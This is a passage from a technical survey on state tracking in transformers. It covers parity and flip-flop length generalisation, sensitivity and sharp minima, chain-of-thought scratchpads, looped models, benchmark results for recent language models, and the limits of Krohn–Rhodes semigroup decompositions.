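Liu and colleagues also trained networks on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 128. The tasks were parity and tracking nested brackets of two types, up to four deep. On both, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length, while the LSTM made no errors. The bracket machine is aperiodic, so the problem isn't confined to machines that count modulo a number.

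Unfamiliar totals can't be the whole reason. A random string of 48 symbols has about 24 ones, which is a common total in training, but its last eight positions never occurred there. To separate the two causes, Liu and colleagues added a random number from 0 to 400 to the positions during training, so that training covered every position used in the tests. Accuracy on longer strings improved substantially but remained imperfect. Removing the position encodings had a similar effect. Neither change helps with totals above 40, which are impossible in training but typical of parity strings longer than 80 symbols.

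The type of position encoding also mattered. On the line of nine squares with walls, sine and cosine encodings did about as well at length 40 as an encoding that grows steadily with position, but much worse at length 80.

A scan can also fail on longer inputs, even though it doesn't keep a total. Both mechanisms that Li, Guo and Andreas found in transformers trained on S3 and S5 failed not far beyond the training length. One likely reason is that a scan over 200 inputs needs one more round of composition than a scan over 100, and training on 100 inputs never requires that extra round.

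### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* that transformers learn flip-flops unreliably, even though one attention head only has to look up the latest write. Parity requires much more, because a network must tell apart totals that differ by only one, but the flip-flop result suggests that this difficulty may not be the only reason shortcuts fail.

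Each string in the task alternates instructions with bits. The instructions are w (write), i (ignore) and r (read), and the bit after a read must match the bit after the latest write. For example, "w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0" is valid, but changing the last bit to 1 would make it invalid. The network has to predict the bit after each read. Each string has 512 symbols, 256 of which are instructions.

The training strings were 80% ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads. The main tests changed only these frequencies. *Sparse* strings had 98% ignores, and *dense* strings had 10%. In both, the rest was split equally between writes and reads. The table gives approximate averages that follow from these frequencies.

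| Strings | Ignores | Writes per string | Instructions back to the latest write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 26 | 10 |
| Sparse test | 98% | 4 | up to 100 |
| Dense test | 10% | 115 | 2 |

Apart from a few runs that failed to converge, the transformers made no errors on about 26,500 reads in new strings from the training distribution. On the sparse and dense strings, most of them made occasional errors. The error rate varied widely between training runs that differed only in random seed, and also over the course of a single run. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, compared with 19 million for the main transformer, made no errors in any of 100 runs after one twentieth as much training.

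The flip-flop has no total to memorise, but attention has to find the position where the current bit was written, while the automaton stores only the bit. Late in a training string, the chance that the latest write is more than 100 instructions back is about 1 in 38,000. In a sparse string, it is more than 1 in 3. Much like rare totals in parity, long gaps therefore seldom appear in training but can be common in shifted inputs.

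Distance doesn't explain the errors on dense strings, where the latest write is usually very close. Liu and colleagues describe two weaknesses of attention. The softmax gives every position some weight, so many irrelevant positions can together outweigh the right one. Attention can also concentrate on the wrong write, which is more likely when the string contains many writes. They proved that, in a one-layer network with a simple position encoding, even attention restricted to a single position can land on the wrong one unless the weights satisfy an exact condition.

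They trained 10,625 transformers in all, many of them to test possible repairs.

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data | far fewer of both kinds, with none detected in 6 of 25 runs |
| More strings of the original kind, or more passes over them | fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| More layers, more heads or longer vectors | no consistent effect |
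| Dropout of 0.5 on the input vectors | about 100 times fewer on sparse strings |
| A penalty for spreading attention widely | about 10 times fewer |
| Fixed position encodings instead of learned ones | fewer on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |
| Different optimiser settings | no significant improvement |

Only the first change came close to solving the problem, by including the test strings in the training data. The penalty did sharpen attention, but in one small network the sharpened attention concentrated on an early write that later writes had replaced.

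Small error rates matter more when flip-flops are parts of a larger machine. Suppose each lookup independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. A cascade of ten flip-flops makes 10,000 lookups over 1,000 steps, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem assumes that every part works perfectly, which isn't guaranteed when the parts are learned.

Liu and colleagues also turned the task into sentences about someone switching a light on and off while someone else eats fruit. Open language models of the time, with up to 20 billion parameters, could follow the light switch but became less accurate as the text grew longer. The researchers did not test the hypothesis that the same fault causes ordinary factual errors in language models.

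### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer another explanation for the trouble with parity, based on a task's *sensitivity* rather than on semigroups or totals. Sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. They average this number over all strings of length n.

| Task | Average sensitivity |
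|---|---|
| Parity | n |
| Majority (are more than half the bits 1?) | about √n |
| First bit | 1 |

Attention makes high sensitivity difficult because it averages. Flipping one bit out of n changes an evenly weighted average by only 1/n, but for parity that change has to reverse the answer. The network must therefore amplify the change, and by more as the string gets longer. It can do this with large weights or through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread and so magnifies small differences when the spread is small.

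Longer inputs also magnify errors in the weights. Suppose a network adds up toggles with weights that are 0.1% too large. After 50 toggles the total is off by 0.05, which rounding can correct. After 500 it is off by 0.5, and the network can no longer distinguish odd totals from even ones.

Hahn and Rofin prove a general version of this. Take a transformer with answers of +1 and −1, and change its weights slightly in a random direction. For long enough inputs, the expected squared change in its output is at least

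(average sensitivity) / n,

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For parity the ratio is 1, the same squared error as always answering 0. For majority it falls towards zero as n grows, so the theorem sets no meaningful limit. A network that computes parity therefore sits at a *sharp minimum*, a setting of the weights that works while almost all of its neighbours fail. Even if some setting is right at every length, a network that comes close to it without matching it exactly will fail on sufficiently long strings.

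Their experiments agree with the theorem. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness, which is how much small random changes to the weights affect the output. For parity, sharpness grew steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. In networks learning parity on 25 bits, sharpness jumped when the error dropped. The theorem covers networks in which every position can attend to every other, which is not the case in most language models. It describes the possible solutions but not how training moves among them.

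Sensitivity explains failure on long inputs better than the count explanation does, but it can't explain the tests at a fixed length. Every 40-bit string has a parity sensitivity of 40, whether it contains 20 ones or 38, so the difference in those tests comes from how rare the total is.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) connects the two explanations. It studies functions built from parities of small groups of bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh hand-built a network that counts the ones in each group and looks up the answer in its feedforward part. With larger groups, the lookup has to switch between odd and even more often, which makes the network more sensitive to small changes in its weights. Their upper bound on this network's sharpness grows with the cube of the group size. In trained networks, the gap between training and test error also grew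 faster than linearly with group size, and five bits was the largest group size at which they could get training to converge.

Lintilhac and Shaikh also looked inside small trained networks designed to resemble the hand-built one. Some had attention that picked out the right groups of bits, and one had a feedforward part whose output rose and fell repeatedly, as the lookup should. But they describe such close matches as rare, which is a reason not to assume that every network that fails on parity uses the counting mechanism.

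### Comparing sensitivity with the algebra

Among the simplest machines, sensitivity and the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition both predict that parity is harder to learn than the flip-flop. Parity contains a group and has the highest possible sensitivity, while the flip-flop contains no group and has low sensitivity because changing an instruction before the latest write has no effect. Transformers do learn the flip-flop much more easily, but neither account predicts the occasional errors they still make on it.

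The algebraic and sensitivity accounts differ on larger groups. In any group, replacing one factor of a product with a different element always changes the product, so C60, A4 × C5 and A5 are all maximally sensitive if we extend the definition of sensitivity from bits to group elements. But the transformers that He and colleagues trained were perfect on C60, much worse on A4 × C5 and at chance on A5. Algebra explains this ordering, but sensitivity can't, because it is the same for all three groups. The perfect score on C60 also shows that high sensitivity needn't prevent learning at moderate lengths.

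For machines that mix groups with resets, sensitivity may predict difficulty better than the presence of a group does. The toggle-and-reset machine contains the same group as the parity counter, but its sensitivity stays low on random strings because nothing before the latest reset matters. A transformer that used Liu and colleagues' construction would compute the parity of all the toggles since the start, which would bring the difficulty back. Training the same network on parity and on this machine, then testing both on longer strings, would help show which property matters more.

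### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

Hahn and Rofin explain why some tasks are hard to extend to longer strings. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) ask when a network trained on short strings is certain to succeed on longer ones.

They replace ordinary training with an idealised procedure. For each n, the procedure selects from the transformers that can read up to n symbols and are right on every string of length up to n/2, choosing one with nearly the lowest possible penalty. The penalty increases with the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights, the numerical precision and the strength of position-based attention between distant positions. The transformers must also work wherever the string starts within the range of positions, much like Liu and colleagues' networks with shifted positions.

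By the main theorem, this procedure succeeds exactly when a single *limit transformer* can perform the task at every length. Success means that, from some n onwards, the chosen networks are right on all strings of length up to n and their penalty stays bounded. A limit transformer has a fixed size and fixed-precision weights. Its position encodings must also repeat with some period, and any further effect of position on attention must depend only on the distance between two symbols and vanish beyond some distance.

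The proof works because a bounded penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake on some string of finite length. Once the training strings are long enough to include all those mistakes, only correct algorithms remain.

These conditions group the constructions from earlier sections differently than the algebra does. The majority construction meets them, although no finite automaton can decide majority for every length. It averages all the bits and compares the result with one half, which requires no positions and no extra units for longer strings. The parity and flip-flop constructions both fail the conditions, although parity and the flip-flop are opposites in the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition. The parity lookup needs more units as the possible totals increase, so no fixed-size network can contain it for every length. The flip-flop head's score rises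 along the whole string so that later writes win, so it neither repeats nor vanishes with distance.

An algebraic analysis can still predict performance on longer inputs well if it accounts for the network's arithmetic. Whether a language is R-trivial correctly predicted all of Li and Cotterell's results on longer strings. The division between groups and flip-flops was too coarse to predict one of these results, a failure on a star-free language close to a flip-flop task.

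To find out which tasks meet the conditions, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language that can count the earlier positions with a given property and compare the counts. If a C-RASP program can solve a task, the idealised procedure eventually generalises to longer strings. In experiments on algorithmic tasks and formal languages, the theory predicted both successes and failures of ordinary training. However, the theorem doesn't give the required training length, and real training doesn't minimise this penalty.

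Later work has mostly extended this framework. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard tool for studying length generalisation in transformers, and also describes a newer variant, C*-RASP, with a similar guarantee. Both guarantees assume idealised learning and cover only networks with no position encodings or with a separate encoding for each position. Most current language models use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account its authors know of, and adds a polynomial result for strings written in a compressed form, where exponents stand for repeated blocks.

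This newer theory makes the failures easier to predict but doesn't remove them. Changing the architecture has had a clearer effect, as the StateBench results for recurrent layers showed.

### Good directions from a bad map

The networks in most of these experiments received the correct state or answer as a label. Language models usually learn only to predict the next symbol, and accurate predictions can hide errors about the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect-4. Players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. With columns 1,000 disks high, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

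A better test compares continuations several steps long. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states of a minimal automaton accept different sets of continuations. Vafa and colleagues derive two measures from this. The first checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second checks whether the model, given two sequences that lead to different states, identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them.

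Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The automaton is the street map, with 4,580 intersections as states and 9,846 streets as transitions. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and the models usually found the shortest route between two intersections, but they did poorly on these measures. The map reconstructed from their outputs included streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models' performance fell sharply when detours forced them off their planned routes.

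A detour changes the input distribution, much as changing the frequency of ones does. The automaton stays the same, but the model reaches familiar intersections by unfamiliar routes. A correct model can ignore the route once it has identified the intersection. The taxi results don't show what the models tracked instead, so they aren't direct evidence of the counting shortcut. But the first measure would detect that shortcut too, because strings with 20 ones and with 38 ones leave a parity counter in the same state, while a network that relies on the total may treat them differently.

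## Does writing out intermediate states remove the problem?

Shortcuts fail because the network has to compute the state in a single pass through its layers. But a language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads everything it has already written. If a transformer writes down the automaton's state after each input, it can read that state back and only has to apply one transition at each step.

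The table shows this for five permutations from S5 acting on the letters A to E. Each input lists five places, and the new arrangement takes its letters from those places in the old one. For example, 2 1 3 4 5 swaps the first two letters.

| Input | State the network reads | State it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 1 3 4 5 | A B C D E | B A C D E |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | B A C D E | A C D E B |
| 1 4 3 2 5 | A C D E B | A E D C B |
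| 3 1 2 4 5 | A E D C B | D A E C B |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | D A E C B | B C E A D |

Every row applies the same rule, q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t). A fixed number of layers can do this because a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every case. The network works as a recurrent machine that stores its state in the text, so it never has to combine two inputs with each other. It therefore needs no decomposition, and it doesn't matter whether the group is solvable.

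The written state has to contain enough information for the next transition. If the network wrote only the first letter, it would have written only B after the first input and couldn't tell that the second input brings A to the front. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes this condition in its theory. In its experiments, models trained with written steps handled longer chains than they had seen in training, and explicitly tracking the current state was crucial.

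### How many written steps are enough?

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows what a transformer of constant depth and precision gains from writing more steps. The table gives the results for inputs of length n.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | only problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve |
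| About n | every regular language, including the word problem for S5 |
| Any polynomial in n | exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve |

For the last two rows, the network evaluates a circuit one gate at a time. The position encoding gives the next gate's type and the locations of its two inputs. Attention fetches those two values, the feedforward part computes the gate, and the network writes out the result for later steps to use. Simulating an automaton takes a fixed number of gates per input symbol, so about n steps are enough.

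Writing log n steps doesn't help because a text of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every bit matches what the network would have written.

The theorem allows a different network for each n, with the circuit stored in its position encodings. It therefore doesn't show that training can find a single rule that works at every length.

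Li and colleagues also trained transformers on products in S5 in three ways. Some networks received only the final product as a label. Others also received the running products as labels, but didn't write them out or read them back. A third set wrote out the running products. Only the third set learned the task well, and its advantage was largest for shallow networks. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. The extra labels alone can't explain the gain, since the second set had them too. On counting modulo 7, whose group is solvable, shallow networks did well at moderate lengths with the extra labels alone.

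The networks that wrote steps got credit for a string only if they predicted every written token correctly, given the correct tokens before it. If a network always writes its most likely token, this is the same as producing the whole chain without a mistake. Each network was trained and tested at a single length, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned rule works on longer strings.

### Making the network use what it writes

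Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments on shifted and longer inputs, this time inserting the correct state after each symbol of the training strings (a *scratchpad*). At test time, the network filled in the states itself.

The scratchpad alone didn't improve accuracy on longer strings. The network could still attend to all the earlier inputs, so it could learn the same shortcut without using the written states. Liu and colleagues therefore added a *recency bias*, which gives nearby positions more weight in attention. This suits the recurrent solution because the latest state and the next input are both close by.

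With both the scratchpad and the recency bias, accuracy stayed perfect on all the tests that ordinary transformers had failed: shifted strings for parity, and longer strings for both parity and nested brackets. Liu and colleagues didn't expect the recency bias to help without the scratchpad, because parity depends equally on every input, however far back.

### What the neurons compute

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of GPT-2-style transformers that write out their states. They trained the transformers on the 60-element groups C60, A4 × C5 and A5 to read a whole sequence and then write its running products. The transformers were nearly perfect on all three groups, even when a sequence had 100 times as many elements as the network had layers. As in earlier experiments, transformers that didn't write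 out steps failed on long sequences from both A4 × C5 and A5. Writing out the states therefore removed the difficulty with A5, which the algebra predicts, and the difficulty with A4 × C5, which it doesn't.

Activation patching on A5 showed that the feedforward layers mattered much more than individual attention heads. The first feedforward layer processes the current input, and the last few produce the next state at the position of the latest written state. The final feedforward layer accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

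Each step combines one of 60 inputs with one of 60 states, so there are 3,600 possible pairs, and 60 of them lead to each next state. For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues found the 60 pairs where it contributed most and compared them with the 60 pairs that lead to each state. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, but only 39% of the neurons two layers earlier. The threshold was fairly low, at 12 matching pairs out of 60, though a random neuron would match only one on average. For about 15% of the last layer's neurons, all 60 pairs matched.

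They also compared the sets of neurons active on different pairs. Two pairs activated almost identical sets if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different sets if they did not. They concluded that the network contains the finite automaton. They found similar neurons for the other two groups and in a larger model.

These neurons form something like a transition table, sorted by the complete next state. Nothing in this result resembles the simple factors, but the analysis didn't look for them. Each step multiplies two group elements. Chughtai and colleagues found representations in networks that solve this problem, and Stander and colleagues found cosets, so the calculation within a step could have a finer structure that sorting by the next state doesn't reveal.

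### Wrong states, missing states and longer sequences

A network that relies on written states also repeats the errors in them. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest state with a wrong one, accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7%. Wrong states further back had almost no effect. A correct recurrent machine should behave this way on a group, because the same input always sends different states to different states, so a wrong state leads to a wrong next state.

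For the same reason, an error in a group never goes away by itself. If the network in the example had written E A D C B after the third input, with A and E exchanged, it would have ended with B C A E D, where they are still exchanged. In a machine with resets, the next complete reset would remove the error. So the machine's algebra affects how long an error lasts, even when the network doesn't need the decomposition to represent the machine.

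Training on chains that contained wrong states raised accuracy after an error from 1.7% to 89.6%. The network learned to recover the correct state from its internal vectors at the previous step. Blocking attention to that position in the last layer prevented a probe from finding the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on chains with some states randomly left out. Probes found the next state, the one after it and the one after that in successively later layers. Suppressing the next state also removed the one after it, so the layers seem to apply one transition after another. This resembles the sequential algorithm that Li, Guo and Andreas looked for in transformers without written steps and didn't find.

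*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tests whether language models rely on the states they write. The task is to track four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps. In one condition, the model has to continue a partial solution, given in the prompt, in which one state has been replaced by a different arrangement. Larger models followed the written steps more.

The networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments still failed on longer sequences. After training on sequences of up to 20 elements, with position encodings removed to help them generalise, they got 98% of sequences right at length 21, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths.

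The transition rule is the same at every length, so the problem is more likely to be finding the right input. In this format, all n inputs come before the written states, so the network has to look back about n places to input i when it writes state i. Training on 20 elements never requires it to look back 25 places. Liu and colleagues' networks didn't have this problem because each input was next to the state it changed. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that writing out states works on longer inputs only if the network can also find the input it needs for each state.

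### The cost, and models that loop

Writing out T states takes at least T sequential passes through the network, while a scan needs only about log T rounds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scratchpad completely loses the speed advantage of a shortcut. Training is still parallel because the correct states are already in the text, so the network can process all positions together.

*Looped transformers* are a possible compromise. They apply the same layers repeatedly without writing anything out, and each loop processes all positions in parallel. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes the number of loops from the number of transitions the task requires. Some designs use one loop per input, while others set the number of loops independently. About log T loops could be enough for a scan. According to *PAR* (2026), looped models can simulate chain of thought but often underuse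 their available depth.

In practice, looping has helped transformers handle longer sequences, but it has not removed the limit on length. The looped transformers that Zhang and colleagues tested stayed accurate on longer sequences than ordinary ones did, but eventually failed. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) also found that looping improved state tracking on longer sequences, while making an ordinary transformer larger gave no comparable gain. Accuracy still approached chance on much longer sequences.

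The *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) instead feeds the result at each token into the calculation for the next. With eight layers, it was 97.3% accurate on sequences of 256 swaps from S5, eight times the training length. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 0.85%, about the same as guessing among the 120 permutations. The recurrent model doesn't have to write out intermediate states, but it still has to process the tokens one after another.

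A variant that processed tokens in chunks of four remained 99% accurate on parity at length 64, but its accuracy on S5 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. This fits the algebra, since a network can combine four toggles by counting them but has to account for order when it combines four swaps.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) also trains models to pass information forward without writing out every step. On parity and variable assignment, a small language model trained this way generalised better to longer inputs than one that used written steps.

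Code also sometimes reveals states, when a program prints a variable. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, trained networks on programs that permute variables and print some of the values. Recurrent networks capable of state tracking did well, but transformers still failed. A transformer has to track the state between printed values, so a few written states may not be enough.

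### Current reasoning models

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested whether writing out a long chain of thought before answering lets reasoning models follow permutations in S5. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model combined two permutations correctly in 3 of 100 cases without visible reasoning and in 96 of 100 with it. Without visible reasoning, the model usually copied the latest permutation as its answer. The limit on constant-depth networks can't explain these failures, because even a shallow network can combine two permutations.

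With reasoning, the same model got every sequence right at lengths 8, 16 and 32, writing about 240 tokens per permutation. It was less reliable on longer sequences, getting every state right in 23 of 25 sequences at length 64 and one of four at length 256.

In a harder test, Lee gave each model five documents, each describing five people who swap rooms 1,000 times. Lee asked where everyone ended up and told the models not to run code.

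| Model | Documents right, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

Five documents are too few to rank the models, and a model could solve one of them by answering that nobody had moved. But the best models can clearly follow 1,000 swaps in a non-solvable group. Each step has to be very reliable, because even an average of one error per 1,000 swaps would make most of the answers wrong.

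The reasoning was also slow. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 27,700 tokens and took 136 seconds per document. When Lee asked it only to list the swaps and used a small program to combine them, the time fell to about 10 seconds. Eight models, including the four that had scored zero, solved all five documents this way, although three other small models did not. The four that had scored zero could read the individual swaps, so their earlier failures came from combining them.

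Longer tasks remain difficult. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* found that leading models' accuracy on the solvable and general levels of StateBench fell to chance when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

Lee repeated part of this test and found that two models scored low for different reasons. On solvable tasks of about 32,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 was right on all 17 tasks that it finished but reached the output limit on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol reached the limit on only two of 30 tasks but got just one right. Quadrupling the limit and raising the reasoning effort increased its score to only four. When GPT-6 Sol could write and run a program, it solved 25 of the 30.

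## What can a semigroup decomposition not describe?

A transformer that writes out its states can follow an automaton without using the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, even though the decomposition describes the automaton correctly.

### One function, many algorithms

A language's syntactic semigroup depends only on which strings belong to the language. Two networks that give the same answer to every string therefore have the same semigroup, even if they compute the answers differently. The two kinds of transformer that Li, Guo and Andreas found for S3 are an example.

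The algebra is also a poor guide to how complicated a mechanism is. DeDeo decomposed automata built by feeding the output of XOR gates back into a small register. With a three-bit register and two possible inputs, one gate could produce a simple group of 168 elements at the top level. With two gates, the top-level group was S4, which has 24 elements and is solvable. On a four-bit register, a single gate produced A8, which has 20,160 elements.

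The best reply is to study the network's own states instead of the function it computes. For example, the toggle-and-reset machine has four operations, but the cascade that simulates it with the parity counter p and memory m has six. So the semigroup of a network's internal states can differ between two algorithms that always give the same output.

Semigroup decompositions work best for recurrent networks, where the hidden vector is the state. A transformer may have far too many states to list, and position encodings can prevent it from having a fixed semigroup. Even a complete list of states and transitions leaves out how the network computes each transition. For example, a network that multiplies elements of S5 using representations has the same multiplication table as one that uses cosets.

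The decomposition shows which simple groups a network's layers must contain. This is more useful for ruling algorithms out than for identifying the one the network uses, because many algorithms usually remain possible.

### Many cascades for one machine

A machine can also have several decompositions. A counter modulo 6 splits into a counter modulo 2 and a counter modulo 3, and either can come first. The choice of decomposition method matters much more for machines that lose information.

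The *holonomy* method, which H. Paul Zeiger developed in the 1960s and Samuel Eilenberg improved, usually gives compact decompositions. Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv (2015) explain in *Computational Holonomy Decomposition of Transformation Semigroups* that each level of the cascade picks a smaller set of states within the previous one, until only the current state remains.

An agent moves along a line of three squares, numbered 0 to 2, with a wall at each end. After a move left, it is on square 0 or 1, and after a move right, it is on square 1 or 2. The first level therefore only has to store the direction of the last move, f, which is 0 for left and 1 for right. The second level stores s, which is 0 for the lower of the two possible squares and 1 for the upper one. When the agent changes direction, s keeps its value. When it moves the same way twice in a row, s becomes 0 for left and 1 for right.

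| Input | f | s | Square = f + s |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two flip-flops are enough, and their four combined states stand for three squares. Square 1 has two codes, depending on which way the agent last moved.

The method of Diekert and colleagues, which the first section used to explain the proof, gives a different cascade. Suppose it singles out the input "left". One machine counts the moves to the right since the last move to the left, up to two, or stores the agent's current square if there has been no move to the left. This takes six states. Another machine stores the square that the agent reached with its last move to the left, which takes two. Together they have 12 combined states instead of four, and the six-state machine still needs splitting,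 because "right" merges some of its states but not all of them. Diekert and colleagues say that holonomy is probably the most efficient method and that theirs is nearly as good.

An older method, V ∪ T, is much worse. It splits a semigroup into two smaller ones, V and T, then splits each of those the same way. V and T can overlap, so the same pieces appear repeatedly. The table uses the machines whose inputs can produce every map from n states to themselves. The V ∪ T figures come from *Algebraic Hierarchical Decompositions of Finite State Automata* (Egri-Nagy, 2005) and *Algebraic Hierarchical Decomposition of Finite State Automata* (Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv).

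| Number of states | Elements in the semigroup | V ∪ T | Holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 levels | 1 level |
| 4 | 256 | 401 components | 3 levels |

The two-state machine is the toggle-and-reset machine again. Two of its three V ∪ T levels have only one state and do nothing. The holonomy method does not split the machine, because each input is already a permutation or a complete reset. Splitting it gives p and m.

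For four states, the three holonomy levels contain the groups S4, S3 and S2, along with resets. Splitting them completely gives seven simple groups and six flip-flops, which is still far fewer than 401 components.

Even a short cascade can have many redundant states. When the inputs generate all maps on n states, the holonomy method gives n − 1 levels but n! codes, so a ten-state machine of this kind has nine levels and 3,628,800 codes. The method also requires examining every set of states that the inputs can produce, and there can be nearly 2ⁿ of these.

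Machines with a simple structure often avoid this worst case. On a line of nine squares with walls, the inputs can produce only 45 of the 511 nonempty sets of squares, the ones that form an unbroken stretch. The cascade has eight flip-flops, but two layers of attention can do the same task with a running sum.

Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem for anyone looking for a decomposition inside a network, because with enough candidate cascades, one may seem to fit by chance. The simple groups are better evidence because any simple group that divides the machine must occur in every cascade for it. The order of the parts and the number of copies can vary, so matching them means little unless the researchers chose the cascade in advance. *Representation Independent Decompositions of Computation* (Egri-Nagy and Nehaniv, 2025) proposes a more flexible, stepwise method that doesn't depend on how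 the machine is represented, but that flexibility also allows more candidates.

### Quantities that are hard to compute

Even a basic algebraic question about an automaton, whether it is aperiodic, can be hard to answer. Sang Cho and Dung Huynh proved in 1991 that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Most researchers expect such problems to need more than polynomial time in the worst case.

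This hardly matters for the machines in most experiments. A five-state automaton has at most 3,125 maps, and a computer can list them all immediately. A ten-state automaton can have 10 billion, and a 20-state one about 10²⁶. Some large automata still have small semigroups, such as the 120-state machine for S5, which has only 120 maps.

Another natural quantity is the *Krohn–Rhodes complexity* of a semigroup. Here the cascade may use any groups, simple or not, and any aperiodic semigroups. The complexity is the smallest number of groups in a wreath product that the semigroup divides. In other words, it is the smallest n for which the semigroup divides a product of the form

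Aₙ ≀ Gₙ ≀ … ≀ A₁ ≀ G₁ ≀ A₀,

where each G is a group and each A is aperiodic. Aperiodic semigroups have complexity 0 and nontrivial groups have complexity 1. The semigroup of all maps on n states has complexity n − 1.

Krohn-Rhodes complexity counts how often a cascade has to alternate between groups and resets. It ignores how hard each group is to simulate, so it doesn't predict how many layers a network needs. Parity and A5 both have complexity 1, because each is a single group. The semigroup of all maps on four states has complexity 3, but every group in it is solvable, so a transformer of constant depth can simulate it, though such a transformer probably can't simulate A5.

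Complexity is also hard to calculate, because it is a minimum over infinitely many cascades. Any particular cascade gives an upper bound, which can be far too high. One standard upper bound, the semigroup's depth, counts how many nontrivial groups can occur one below another as maps lose information. For the one-to-one maps between subsets of k points, the depth is k − 1, but the complexity is 1 for any k above 1.

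For more than 50 years, no one knew whether an algorithm could always find the complexity. Talwar (1997), in *On Calculating the Krohn-Rhodes Decomposition of Automata*, announced an algorithm for deciding whether the complexity is 1. *Decidability of Krohn-Rhodes Complexity 1 for Finite Semigroups and Automata* (2021) also gave a proof for that case. Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling (2024), in *Decidability of Krohn–Rhodes complexity for all finite semigroups and automata*, extended the result to every value. They credit the case of complexity 1 to their own earlier paper.

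Outside confirmation has been slow. The survey *Pseudovarieties of semigroups* (2025) calls the result remarkable "once confirmed". *Complexity of Finite Semigroups* (Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling, 2025), published in Semigroup Forum in October 2025, outlines the proof, and its abstract describes the two proof papers as submitted. *The Margolis-Rhodes Monoid of Continuous Functions on a Graph* (Margolis and Rhodes, 2026) still cited both as preprints in September 2026, so the full proof had probably not appeared in a journal by then.

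Even if the proof is correct, the algorithm may be of little practical use. Margolis and Rhodes study a family of semigroups, one for each graph, in which no map sends more than two points to the same place. The complexity of these semigroups is at most 2. It is exactly 2 for a cycle of at least 4 points, and they prove that it is also 2 for a path of at least 14 points. They reach these results by separate arguments for each family, not by running a general algorithm. *Aperiodic Flows on Finite Semigroups II* (Margolis and Rhodes, 2026) also reduces the question of whether a semigroup has complexity 1 to a narrower class of semigroups.

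The status of the proof matters little for neural networks, since none of the depth theorems in the earlier sections uses Krohn–Rhodes complexity.

### Memory that grows with the input

The theorem applies to finite machines, but language models also do tasks that need unlimited memory. One example is checking whether brackets match. A string of k opening brackets needs exactly k closing brackets to complete it, so every k has a different effect and the semigroup is infinite. Copying a string requires even more memory, because every possible string has to lead to a different state. Recall, where the network must repeat the value that came with a given key, also has an infinite semigroup if the number of keys has no limit.

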